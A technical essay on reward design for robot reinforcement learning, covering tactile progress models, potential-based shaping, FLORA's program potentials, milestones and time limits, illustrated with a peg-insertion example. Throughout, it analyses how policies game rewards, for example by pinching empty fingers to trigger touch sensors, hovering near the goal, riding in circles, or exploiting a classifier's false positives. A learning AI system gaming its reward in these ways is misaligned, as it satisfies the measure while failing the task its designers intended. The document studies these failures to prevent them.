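Unscrewing a light bulb is harder still, because the same view recurs with every new grip and the amount of thread left in the socket, unlike the number of dishes on a rack, is mostly hidden. Even a stage network that recognized each grip and turn perfectly couldn't tell from the current images how much of the task remained.

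## Rewards learned from force and touch

A camera cannot show how much thread is left in a bulb's socket, and it also misses much of what determines whether a peg goes into a hole. Suppose two soft-padded fingers hold the peg, and the image shows its tip at the mouth of the hole. Until something moves, the image looks the same whether the grip is firm or about to slip, whether the peg is pressing on the rim or leaning against the wall of the hole a millimetre further down, and whether the arm is pushing straight down or mostly sideways.

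A tactile deformation map records how far each point on a pad's surface has moved from its resting position, in three directions. A firm grasp compresses a broad patch of both pads. If the peg's tip lands on the rim of the hole, the block pushes the peg upward, and the peg drags the surface of both pads up with it. This deformation along the surface is called shear. If the tip leans against a wall of the hole, the peg turns slightly between the fingers, which twists the pads or presses harder on one end of them than the other.

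The example arm's force and torque sensor measures only the total load, which reveals less about the grip than fingertip sensors do. *Self-Supervised Regrasping using Spatio-Temporal Tactile Features and Reinforcement Learning* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) used data from 500 grasps to predict whether a robot hand would keep hold of an object. The predictions were 91% accurate with fingertip readings and 70% accurate with readings from a force and torque sensor.

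Touch sensing also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure the peg's location. The pads shear upward whether the peg rests on the rim, reaches the bottom of the hole, or presses on the table beside the block.

### Touch for the policy and touch for the reward

Touch can be an input to the policy, where it helps choose the next action, or to the reward, where it affects which actions training reinforces. The touch sensors can be removed after training if only the reward uses them, but not if the policy does.

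Fairly strong evidence supports using touch as a policy input. In *MimicTouch*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2023) recorded people inserting a cylinder by hand, with a touch sensor on a fingertip and a contact microphone at the base of the hole. A robot that copied the most similar recorded moment succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts when it used touch and sound, and in 1 of 25 when it used neither. But *VTAM* (2026) warns that a policy may underuse touch when images are enough to predict the demonstrated actions. Images would nearly be enough for five clean insertions of the peg.

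*See to Touch* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested the two uses separately on a four-fingered hand with 15 touch sensors. The robot had one demonstration and up to 30 minutes of practice for each of six tasks. The reward used optimal transport to measure how closely the last ten frames of the rollout matched the last frame of the demonstration.

| Policy receives | Reward uses | Successes, six tasks | Successes, peg task |
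|---|---|---|---|
| Images and touch | Images | 44 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Images and touch | Images and touch | 21 of 60 | 6 of 10 |
| Images | Images | 19 of 60 | 6 of 10 |
| Touch | Touch | 23 of 60 | 6 of 10 |

Adding touch to the policy's input raised the total from 19 to 44, but adding it to the reward as well cut the total to 21. Guzey and colleagues found that policies trained with touch in the reward could settle on pinching the fingers together, because this activated the sensors. Holding a slender object produces sensor readings much like those from an empty pinch, so the policy could earn the reward without holding the object.

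This is evidence against one way of using touch in a reward, in which the reward came from a single success and no negative example marked the empty pinch as a failure. The image reward was also sensitive to camera position. When the researchers moved the camera by about 2 cm and trained again with the old demonstration, successes at unstacking bowls fell from nine in ten to six in ten. After a 12 cm move and a change of angle, they fell to one in ten. The researchers suggest that adding touch to the reward might help with this, despite their own results.

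### TaRL: progress from deformation maps

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, trained a reward model on touch alone, using failed attempts as well as successes. They kept ReWiND's design and replaced the video with deformation maps from two fingers. The model estimates progress as follows:

1. Take 16 evenly spaced moments from the attempt so far, each with one map per finger. Early in the attempt, repeat the latest moment to make up the number.
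2. Divide all the maps by the largest displacement found in any of them.
3. Use a small image network to turn each map into a vector, and join the vectors of the two fingers.
4. Feed the 16 joined vectors to a transformer with causal attention, which means that the output for each moment depends only on that moment and earlier ones.
5. Convert the last output into a progress estimate between 0 and 1.

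The history matters because a firm grip feels similar whether the robot is carrying the peg or waiting above the hole. Causal attention also prevents later events from changing the reward for an earlier step, which can happen with optimal transport.

TaRL trains with a squared error loss and labels successful and rewound recordings the same way ReWiND does. It also adds failed recordings and labels every moment in them 0, including the parts that went well. Suppose a firm grasp comes 40% of the way through the successful recordings, occurs equally often in failed ones, and feels the same in both. Ignoring rewound recordings, the estimate that minimizes the squared error is 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0. The model therefore mixes progress with the chance of eventual success, and that chance depends on which failures the researchers happened to record.

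Rewinding also suits touch less well than video. A reversed video of an insertion looks like a withdrawal, but a reversed tactile recording still shows the pads sheared upward, whereas friction in a real withdrawal drags them down. Pulling out a wedged peg is therefore out of distribution for this model unless it appears in the failed recordings, where it is labeled 0.

### What normalisation removes

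Dividing by the largest displacement removes information about the absolute size of the forces. Suppose the pads move 0.2 mm when the robot grasps the peg and 0.5 mm when the peg reaches the bottom of the hole. After division, the values are 0.4 and 1. If the robot presses hard enough to double both displacements, they become 0.4 mm and 1.0 mm. Division again gives 0.4 and 1, so the robot gets the same reward.

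Much of the information survives the division. All three directions and both fingers share one divisor, so the model can still detect which way the force points and how it changes. A jam that suddenly loads the pads four times as hard as the grasp did would stand out. Pressing harder on a soft pad also tends to enlarge the contact patch, which is still visible after the division. Before contact, however, the largest displacement may be only sensor noise, which the division scales up to the full range.

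The model can transfer to objects that need different forces. Wu, Chang and colleagues trained it on placing a box, then used it unchanged to train a policy that places a can. The model separated successes from failures on the new task and sped up learning. The researchers credit normalisation for this kind of transfer, but they did not test the model without it.

Losing the force magnitude matters most when too much force is the failure, as with soft fruit or a brittle connector. If a robot squeezes too hard from start to finish, its normalised maps may look much like those of a gentle success. Labelling such attempts as failures would then give nearly identical inputs contradictory labels.

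The designer would have to add a separate term for absolute force, and a policy may still press too hard if that term is too small. In *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting*, Ma (2026) studied a simulated arm that had to lift a box 10 cm without either finger pressing harder than 8 newtons. The reward rises to 1 with height and falls by ½((*F* − 8)/8)² for each finger whose force *F* exceeds the limit. A finger pressing at 10 newtons lowers the reward by only 0.03, so a policy can earn more reward by lifting with too much force than by failing to lift.

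The results fit this arithmetic. Training on the reward inside a learned world model raised the lifting rate from 29% to 62% across all test conditions. The rate of lifts that also stayed within the force limit rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −3.9 to 6.4). Some of the excess force may have come from a scripted lowering phase that the policy didn't control.

A simple controller that adjusted only the gripper, to keep its force near 5 newtons, did much better. Under familiar conditions, it succeeded while staying within the limit in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for a fully scripted lift. When the limit is known, a controller that measures the force may work better than a penalty in the reward.

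### What the comparisons measure

In TaRL's simulated experiments, the reward model learned from 200 successful and 800 failed recordings for each of four tasks, so these experiments do not test learning from few demonstrations. Wu, Chang and colleagues took the recordings from different points in the training of another policy, so they already had a policy that sometimes succeeded. The object was in the same position in every recording, and the new policies then trained with it in other positions.

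The baseline also had dense rewards for reaching, lifting, transporting and placing the object. The researchers deliberately left out terms for a stable grasp or precise contact, then added TaRL's progress estimate at every step with a weight of 0.175 (0.2 for placing the box). The success rate for threading a nut rose from 34% to 56%, averaged over three training runs. This shows that touch can supply information missing from a handwritten reward, but it doesn't show that touch can replace the handwritten reward entirely.

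They made several further comparisons in simulation:

- **Visual reward.** They trained ReWiND on recordings with the object in several positions. At new positions, the gap between its average scores for successes and failures fell from 0.5 to 0.1. TaRL, trained at one position, still separated them. In one successful gear assembly, the visual reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the target, and the tactile reward kept rising until the end.
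- **Both rewards.** Combining touch and vision sped up training, and success on peg insertion rose substantially. The combination also doubled the total weight of the learned rewards, to 0.35, which could explain part of the gain.
- **Handwritten tactile reward.** On nut threading, policies learned more slowly with a reward for holding the object, based on a tactile grasp detector. Like STDR's grasp check, this detector gives no guidance on what to do after the grasp. A handwritten reward for turning the nut with the right force would have been a harder test.
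- **Touch in the policy.** TaRL still helped when the policy and its value estimate received touch as input, so the reward added something that touch as an input had not supplied.

The real-robot experiments used less data, with 260 recorded attempts at each of two tasks, picking up a cube and inserting a peg. To train the reward model, a person steered the arm through 40 successful and 40 failed attempts per task. The policy was trained on another 90 successes and 90 failures per task, recorded with the object elsewhere.

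The success rate for picking up the cube rose from 37% to 97%. In the peg task, TaRL raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for picking up the peg but only 10 for inserting it, the step where contact should matter most.

The real-robot baseline had only a sparse reward, assigned by a person. The researchers did not test a dense visual reward on the real robot, so some of the gain may come simply from having a dense reward. They also used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. As with SARM's weighted cloning, the results therefore do little to show whether a policy that practises would exploit the reward.

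Another weakness of remote-control recordings, Yu and colleagues point out, is that the operator steers mainly by sight, so the recorded touch did not guide the movement. When people inserted the cylinder with their own hands, 20 of 24 attempts gave usable recordings, compared with 20 of 52 with a SpaceMouse.

### Was TaRL first?

In 2020, DREM used force readings as input to a reward learned from one demonstration. Wu, Lian and colleagues describe its inputs as images and tactile feedback. Wu, Chang and colleagues later described TaRL as the first method, to their knowledge, that learns reinforcement learning rewards from tactile demonstrations, but given DREM, that claim is wrong if read broadly.

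*See to Touch* also includes a reward computed from touch alone, matched to one demonstration. Wu, Chang and colleagues cite that work only for its visual reward. *MimicTouch*, which they don't cite, combines a comparison with the human demonstration and a penalty for slipping. The penalty applies when the learned description of the touch image changes sharply from one step to the next. (As printed, the formula rewards departing from the demonstration, presumably because of a sign error.)

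A narrower claim is more plausible. TaRL trains a progress model on deformation maps alone and shows that the model improves policies. By contrast, DREM also used images, and the touch-based rewards in *See to Touch* did worse than the visual one. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses touch differently, in a reward that scores a policy's planned movements by their consistency with an expert's.

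A robot can also learn a reward from touch without demonstrations. Chebotar and colleagues had the robot lift and shake objects to test whether its grip held, and trained a predictor on the results. With 1,000 grasps and all the sensors, the predictor was 93% accurate. They used it as the reward for learning how to adjust a bad grasp, which helped raise grasping success from 42% to as much as 97%. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) collected 10,000 automatically labeled grasps of 200 objects, but used its predictor to decide whether to lift or try again, not as a reward.

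In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman train a robot to carry out the test itself, such as tugging a table leg to check that it is tight. The result becomes the reward for the policy that screws the leg in. A similar test could show where the peg is. If the robot gently pushes the peg sideways in four directions, a seated peg meets a wall each time, a peg on the rim slides, and a peg beside the block meets resistance on only one side.

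## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A progress estimate can come from images, stages or touch. The simplest way to turn it into a reward is to give the robot its current progress as the reward at every step, but this can fail even when every estimate is correct.

### When hovering beats finishing

Suppose the peg is at progress 0.9, and the robot can either hold it there or push it in the rest of the way. With γ = 0.99, holding it there forever returns

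0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.99² × 0.9 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90

Seating the peg gives a reward of 1. If the rollout ends on success, the robot gets no further reward, so hovering is worth 90 times as much as finishing. With a time limit of 100 steps, hovering is still worth about 57 times as much.

If the rollout continues after success, the robot earns 1 at every step with the peg seated, for a total of 100. Finishing then earns slightly more than hovering, but a risk or a detour can cancel that advantage. If a failed push knocks the peg out of reach for good and leaves progress at 0, pushing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the robot first has to straighten the peg at progress 0.5, finishing is worthwhile only if the straightening takes at most 22 steps, a little over four seconds.

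Rewarding only gains in progress causes a different problem. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. A robot rewarded this way could lower and raise the peg indefinitely.

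One fix is to penalize lost progress too, so that the reward is the change in progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which presents a general reward model for precise manipulation, warns that the robot may still prefer a safe state with high progress to a risky attempt at finishing. Suppose success also earns a reward of 1. From progress 0.9, hovering earns 0, seating the peg earns 1.1, and knocking it away loses 0.9. Pushing is then better than hovering only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. With the success reward alone, pushing is better if it has any chance of success, so the added term has changed the best policy.

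### The discounted change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to the task's own reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *s* is the state before the action and *s*′ the state after it. With progress as the potential, the factor γ is the only difference from the plain change in progress. This is potential-based shaping. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added term is also optimal without it, and the other way round. They also showed that no other kind of term computed from single steps can guarantee this without assumptions about the task, apart from rescaling the original reward.

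The proof is a matter of cancelling terms. These are the first three shaping rewards of a rollout, discounted as they are in the return:

- Step 0: γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)
- Step 1: γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)
- Step 2: γ³Φ(*s*₃) − γ²Φ(*s*₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, so after *N* steps only γᴺΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the rollout never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the rollout started, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount. As Klassen points out, this holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

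Hovering at 0.9 now earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 a step, or −0.9 in total. The table compares the rewards from that point on, with the potential set to 0 once the rollout has ended, as the guarantee requires.

| Starting from progress 0.9 | Success reward only | Progress at every step | Success plus change in progress | Success plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover forever | 0 | 90 | 0 | −0.9 |
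| Seat the peg, ending the rollout | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Knock the peg away, progress stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Every entry in the last column is 0.9 lower than the entry in the first, so the choice between hovering and pushing is the same as with the success reward alone.

The potential terms cancel whatever values the potential takes, so the potential doesn't have to be accurate. For example, the "height" reward favoured leaving the peg on the rim. If it were used as a potential on top of a correct success reward, it would not change the best policy, though it might not help much.

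### FLORA: a program as the potential

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, learn a potential from five demonstrations, using a method called FLORA. The potential is a short computer program that a person can read, and its input is the positions of a few tracked points. The method works like this:

1. Mark the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image, by hand or with an object detector. This takes about a minute for each kind of task. In every new rollout, an image-matching network finds the same regions in the first frame.
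2. Follow points on those regions in three dimensions, and express their positions relative to the objects instead of the camera.
3. Prompt the language model GPT-4.1 to split the task into stages and label the frames of each demonstration with them.
4. Split the demonstrations 60/40, so three of the five are for tuning and two are for validation.
5. Have a language model write several candidate programs. Each takes the current and initial positions of the points and returns a potential and a stage.
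6. Tune the numbers in each program, such as thresholds and weights, by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try.
7. Give the language model the best programs with their scores and plots of their potentials, have it revise them, and repeat.

The whole search takes one to eight hours per task and needs no practice by the robot.

For the peg, a program might use the distance *D* in centimetres from the tip to the mouth of the hole. Until the tip is below the top face and within 1 mm of the hole's axis, the potential is 0.5 × (1 − *D*/10), or 0 if that is negative. After that, it is 0.5 plus 0.1 for each centimetre of depth. A peg on the rim, 2 mm off centre, gets 0.49. A peg beside the block, with its tip 4 cm to the side and 5 cm down, gets 0.18, whereas the "height" reward gave it 1. The language model would supply the structure, and tuning would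 supply numbers such as the 1 mm. The program relies on tracked points, so a tracking error of a millimetre could make the peg on the rim look inserted.

The score that guides the search has three parts: how often the program's stage matches the label, how well the order of the potential values matches the order of the frames, and how often the shaping reward is at least 0. All three are calculated only from successful recordings. On the peg's fifty-step demonstrations, a potential equal to elapsed time divided by ten seconds would score perfectly on the second and third parts. FLORA's program doesn't take time as an input, but the score doesn't penalize it for giving a high potential to a failure.

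### Following time and ranking failures

Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on eight simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using five demonstrations per task from a scripted policy. They measured how consistently the potential rises with time in ten new successes. They then mixed those successes with ten partial successes, made by adding noise to the script, and ten random rollouts, and compared each model's ranking with that of the simulator's handwritten dense reward. A score of 1 on either measure means a perfect order.

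The other models in the table are LIV, a pre-trained vision-language reward model fine-tuned on the five demonstrations; Video-Language Critic (VLC), trained on the same demonstrations; and a version of ReWiND trained on both the demonstrations and its usual data. The last three columns show results from the same ranking test after moving the object and gripper by 40 cm, rotating the camera by 30°, or changing the object's colour and size.

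| Model | Rises with time | Ranks rollouts | Ranking, moved | Ranking, new camera angle | Ranking, changed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| VLC | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ReWiND | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| FLORA | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

FLORA leads in every column. VLC rises with time almost as reliably as ReWiND, but its ranking of rollouts is close to random. Using the simulator's reward as the standard may favour FLORA slightly, since both are handwritten formulas based on positions. The failures were also fairly mild tests, because none came from a policy that had trained on the reward and found its weak points.

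The next table shows what happened when Xu and colleagues changed one part of FLORA at a time.

| Version | Rises with time | Ranks rollouts | Rises with time, moved | Ranking, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, five demonstrations | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Neural network instead of a program | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Three demonstrations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Ten demonstrations | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
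| Stage labels from people | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Points tracked in two dimensions | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Positions not relative to objects | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The neural network had the same tracked points as input and the same training score as the program. It followed time more closely, at 0.99, but its ranking of rollouts fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Variants of ReWiND and SARM showed the same pattern.

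Xu and colleagues conclude that a network without such a structure cannot learn from successes alone where failure begins. They tested only one network on eight tasks, which is thin evidence for such a broad claim. The program also learned only from successes, so its better ranking must come from what the language model had already learned about levers, pegs and buttons. They also call the program the decisive factor in handling new positions, but there it beat the network by only 0.57 to 0.52. Better stage labels made more difference, raising the ranking score to 0.68. GPT-4.1's own labels were right 84.7% of the time.

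Increasing the number of demonstrations from three to five raised the ranking score in new positions from 0.42 to 0.57 but made no difference in familiar ones. Going from five to ten added little. A further test on one task, pulling a lever, suggests that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number. With five demonstrations from across the full range of positions, the ranking score in new positions was 0.92. It fell to 0.71 when the five came from half the range and to 0.17 when they came from an eighth, although the score in familiar positions barely changed. Five peg demonstrations that all start from the same point would have the same weakness.

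Noisy demonstrations did surprisingly little harm as long as some were good. The ranking score in new positions stayed at 0.93 when three of the five demonstrations were noisy, but fell to 0.13 when all five were. With all five noisy, the potential's correlation with time was 1.00.

### What "by construction" covers

Xu and colleagues write that their reward's formal guarantee amounts to "eliminating reward hacking by construction". Their example of hacking is a robot that hovers near the target forever instead of placing the object, and potential-based shaping does rule out this behavior as a best policy.

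*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping preserves the order of all policies' returns, not only which policy is best. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore can't be a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense, however bad the potential is.

The guarantee is only that the shaped reward has the same best policy as the base reward, the one to which the designer adds the shaping. It does not ensure that this policy does what the designer wants. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on the real arm, for example, the sparse reward came from a classifier, and classifiers produce false positives.

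Suppose the peg's classifier labels a peg on the rim as seated and ends the rollout with a reward of 1. Reaching the rim at step 10 then gives a return of 0.90, and seating the peg at step 50 gives 0.61. Adding a perfect potential, one that gives the rim its proper low value, does not change these returns, because the potential is 0 at the start and end of the rollout. The best policy is therefore still to leave the peg on the rim.

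The claim therefore holds for hacking that the dense term would introduce. Hacking that the base reward already allows is still possible, and a faster learner may find it sooner.

### Before training has converged

The theorem compares total returns, but a policy in training learns from individual rewards and rough estimates of what will follow. Single steps in a loop can earn plenty of shaping reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common overstatement that going round a loop earns none. Moving the peg from progress 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.094, and moving it back earns −0.105. The loop as a whole loses a little, but a policy that has learned only about the first step would still favor entering it.

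The wedged peg has the opposite problem. Suppose it is at progress 0.8 and the robot needs ten steps to withdraw it to 0.6. The first step earns 0.99 × 0.78 − 0.8 = −0.028, while leaving the peg wedged earns −0.008 a step. If withdrawing eventually leads to a seated peg, the theorem guarantees that it is still the better choice, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total either way and only withdrawing leads to the success reward. But the robot has to take the larger penalty several times before it can learn this.

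Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of a jammed peg, where they say the reward discourages the correct recovery. They attribute the problem to an assumption that progress never falls along the best path. The proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not make this assumption, but whether the potential gives useful guidance depends on it.

The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. Klassen shows that all values in the shaped task would then be 0. This makes learning easy because the best action always earns 0 on average and any worse action earns less. In the earlier wedged-peg table, value rose from 0.67 to 0.74 during the withdrawal while progress fell. If those values belonged to the best policy, withdrawing would earn 0 per step and staying wedged would earn about -0.007. The five clean insertions can't provide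 this potential because they contain no withdrawals.

Shaping with a potential Φ has much the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects. With unlimited experience, a bad initial estimate does no lasting harm, but a real robot may have only an hour of experience, which may be too little to correct it.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of that harm. It tests several learned progress models as potentials for the same learning algorithm on simulated tasks, with five runs per task. On the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, policies trained with only the sparse reward succeeded 66% of the time after 200,000 steps, while those trained with Robometer's estimate as the potential succeeded 56% of the time. The same guarantee held on a suite of longer tasks with a larger training budget, where Robometer raised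 the average success rate from 27% to 41%, though with a wide spread between runs.

Their own model succeeded 76% of the time on LIBERO-Goal. It learns from frame times in clean successes and from clumsy or failed attempts in which annotators marked where the robot stalled, lost progress or recovered. A dropped cup has no obvious progress value, but the value is clearly lower than it was just before the drop. Training penalizes the model unless it scores the dropped cup lower, usually by at least 0.1, than the cup both before the drop and after the robot picks it up again.

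An ablation shows that the scale of the potential also affects learning. Nie and colleagues trained one version on these comparisons alone. It satisfied 59% of the comparisons in a test set, more than any other version, but its estimates varied by only 0.002 within an average recording, so the shaping reward was almost zero. A version trained on both comparisons and frame times satisfied 54%, and its estimates covered about half the scale. Policies trained with this combined version averaged 36.7% success during training on four tasks, compared with 19.6% for a version trained on frame times alone. No version could change the best policy, and they differed only in how quickly the robot approached it.

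The main benefit of potential-based shaping may be that it needs less careful tuning, rather than that it speeds up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, found that this shaping converged only marginally faster than ordinary dense rewards but was much less sensitive to how the researchers tuned it.

### Milestones and time limits

FLORA adds a second potential, which records the highest progress reached so far. The designer divides the scale into *K* equal levels, called milestones. If *m* is the highest milestone the rollout has reached, and Ψ(*m*) is the sum of the bonuses for all milestones up to *m*, the full reward is

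*R* + [γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)] + [γΨ(*m*′) − Ψ(*m*)]

where *R* is the sparse reward and φ is the program's potential. The value of *m* never falls. If the peg reaches 0.8 and the robot pulls it out, φ drops but Ψ does not.

This differs from a one-time bonus for each milestone. The robot can't collect such a bonus twice, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that it can still change which rollouts are preferable. RARM's reward for new progress is a bonus of this kind, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. FLORA's version gradually removes the bonus by subtracting (1 − γ)Ψ(*m*) from the reward at each step the robot stays at milestone *m*.

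A potential can depend on the past and still leave the best policy unchanged. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials computed from the whole history of states, and Xu and colleagues get the same result by making *m* part of the state.

They introduced milestones to fix what they call potential collapse. They calculate that the shaping rewards of an *N*-step rollout add up to γᴺφ(*s*_N) − φ(*s*₀). A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment therefore earns almost the same shaping reward as one that never grasped it. Milestones separate the two cases by adding γᴺΨ(*m*_N) to the sum.

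The guarantee can break when a rollout ends in a state whose potential isn't 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two states where a rollout can end. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, entering the first adds 100 + 9.9 to the shaped reward, and entering the second adds 990, so the robot learns to prefer the one with no reward. The final potential depends on what the robot did, so unlike −Φ(*s*₀), it doesn't cancel when two policies are compared. Grześ therefore sets the potential to 0 in whatever state a rollout stops, even if it stops because time runs out.

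Suppose the peg robot has a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, so γ¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Each of the five milestones has a bonus of 0.2, and φ starts at 0. A designer might reasonably set the potential to 0 on success, because the task has ended, but forget to do so at the time limit.

| Rollout | Sparse reward only | Final potential always 0 | Final potential 0 only on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats the peg at step 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
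| Hovers at progress 0.9 until time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Reaches 0.9, then returns to the start | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Never leaves the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, hovering is slightly better than finishing. The program's potential contributes 0.33 of the 0.62 and the milestones contribute the other 0.29, so finishing would still be better without the milestones. Larger bonuses would make hovering even better.

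Milestones should separate the bottom two rows, which differ only in the last column. When the final potential is always 0, every rollout that misses the goal in this example has the same return, whatever it achieved on the way. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out this consequence and uses a form of shaping that does not set final potentials to 0.

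Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by considering rollouts that can continue forever, where the leftover shrinks to zero. But their explanation of why milestones help relies on a rollout that stops after *N* steps, where the leftover remains, so it is inconsistent with the proof.

Milestones may still help by changing when the robot receives rewards during a rollout. In simulated lever pulling and peg insertion, Xu and colleagues found that training was unstable with the program's potential alone but converged reliably with milestones. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from better timing or from the leftover.

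A designer can handle a time limit in two ways that keep the best policy unchanged. Nie and colleagues set the potential to 0 whenever a rollout stops, for any reason, and count no reward after that point. The alternative is to keep the potential and have the learner add an estimate of the reward it would have earned if the rollout had continued. The correct estimate is lower in the shaped task than in the original task by the final potential, which cancels the same amount left over in the shaped return.

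Setting the potential to 0 causes a practical problem for a robot whose inputs don't include a clock. In the example with milestones, hovering at 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.017 at each ordinary step and by 1.7 at the last one. The camera images are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which penalty is coming.

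## Do dense rewards explore better than sparse ones?

Potential-based shaping can't improve the best policy, so its only possible benefit is to help the robot find that policy sooner. Designers add other dense rewards largely for the same reason. To learn anything from a reward, a robot has to explore, which means trying actions and finding out which ones pay. The case for dense rewards as an aid to exploration has three premises:

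1. Early in training, the robot almost never earns the sparse reward.
2. The dense reward rises along routes to success, including routes that no demonstration shows.
3. A policy that follows the dense reward still ends up doing the original task.

### How rarely an untrained robot succeeds

Suppose the peg task has three stages: lowering the peg to the mouth of the hole, lining it up and pushing it in. If an untrained policy has a 10% chance of completing each stage it reaches, it completes all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, it earns the sparse reward about once every three hours. It would earn a reward for completing the first stage in 10% of attempts, or about once every 100 seconds.

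Stage rewards keep helping as the robot learns. Once it completes the first stage 90% of the time, it also completes the second in 9% of attempts. Once it has learned the second stage equally well, it seats the peg in about 8% of attempts. It therefore needs no more than about twelve attempts on average to earn the next stage's reward, whereas a robot with only the sparse reward has to complete all three stages by chance before it earns any.

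Robots that learn from scratch do behave this way. When Luo and colleagues ran HIL-SERL without demonstrations or human corrections, it succeeded 0% of the time on all three tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, who built the stage-aware reward STDR, started with an untrained policy and a sparse reward on three simulated tasks and got success rates of 0%, 0% and 1%.

But the calculation depends heavily on the robot's initial skill and where each attempt starts. If behaviour cloning raises the chance of completing each stage to 50%, the robot seats the peg in 12.5% of attempts and earns the sparse reward about every 80 seconds. Even without cloning, 10% of attempts that start with the peg already lined up succeed. Yang, Wang and colleagues also used later starting points to help exploration with their dense reward, RARM, which rewards confident new progress along one recording. In simulation,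 they started training attempts on the five longer tasks partway through a demonstration, because random exploration rarely reached the later parts.

### Five demonstrations on a real arm

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison closest to the peg example. In separate tasks, a real arm had to open a box with a hinged lid, insert a peg into a tight hole, and unscrew a light bulb and put it on the table. The policy started with five demonstrations for the box and peg tasks and 20 for the bulb task. They trained it with RLPD, the algorithm underlying HIL-SERL. RLPD learns from both stored demonstrations and the robot's own practice.

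The table gives successes out of 20 after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training with three rewards: a sparse reward from a success classifier, ReWiND's progress reward, and the sparse reward plus FLORA's shaping.

| Task | Sparse classifier | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Inserting the peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing the bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

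Both dense rewards clearly beat the sparse one on the box and the peg. Xu and colleagues say FLORA learned twice as fast as ReWiND, but tests every 20 minutes are too far apart to confirm this. FLORA could have needed 19 minutes and ReWiND 21, or the difference could have been much larger.

The sparse reward also did not fail completely on the peg. The policy began to succeed between 40 and 60 minutes, and the experiment ended at 60. Luo and colleagues trained most of their policies for more than an hour. A longer run might have helped with the peg but not with the box, where the sparse policy showed no sign of learning.

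Next, they created variants of the box task and trained a policy on each for 30 minutes, reusing the reward models without retraining them. The results are again successes out of 20.

| Change | Sparse classifier | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 × 5 cm | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved by 10 × 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
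| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

We can learn little about the effect of these changes from the sparse reward's zeros, since it had also failed on the original box after twice as long. Comparing the two dense rewards is more useful. ReWiND's policy had opened the original box in 8 of 20 trials after 20 minutes and in all 20 after 40. With the box 10 cm away in both directions, it never succeeded. Giving a reward at every step did not help once the underlying estimates had become unreliable.

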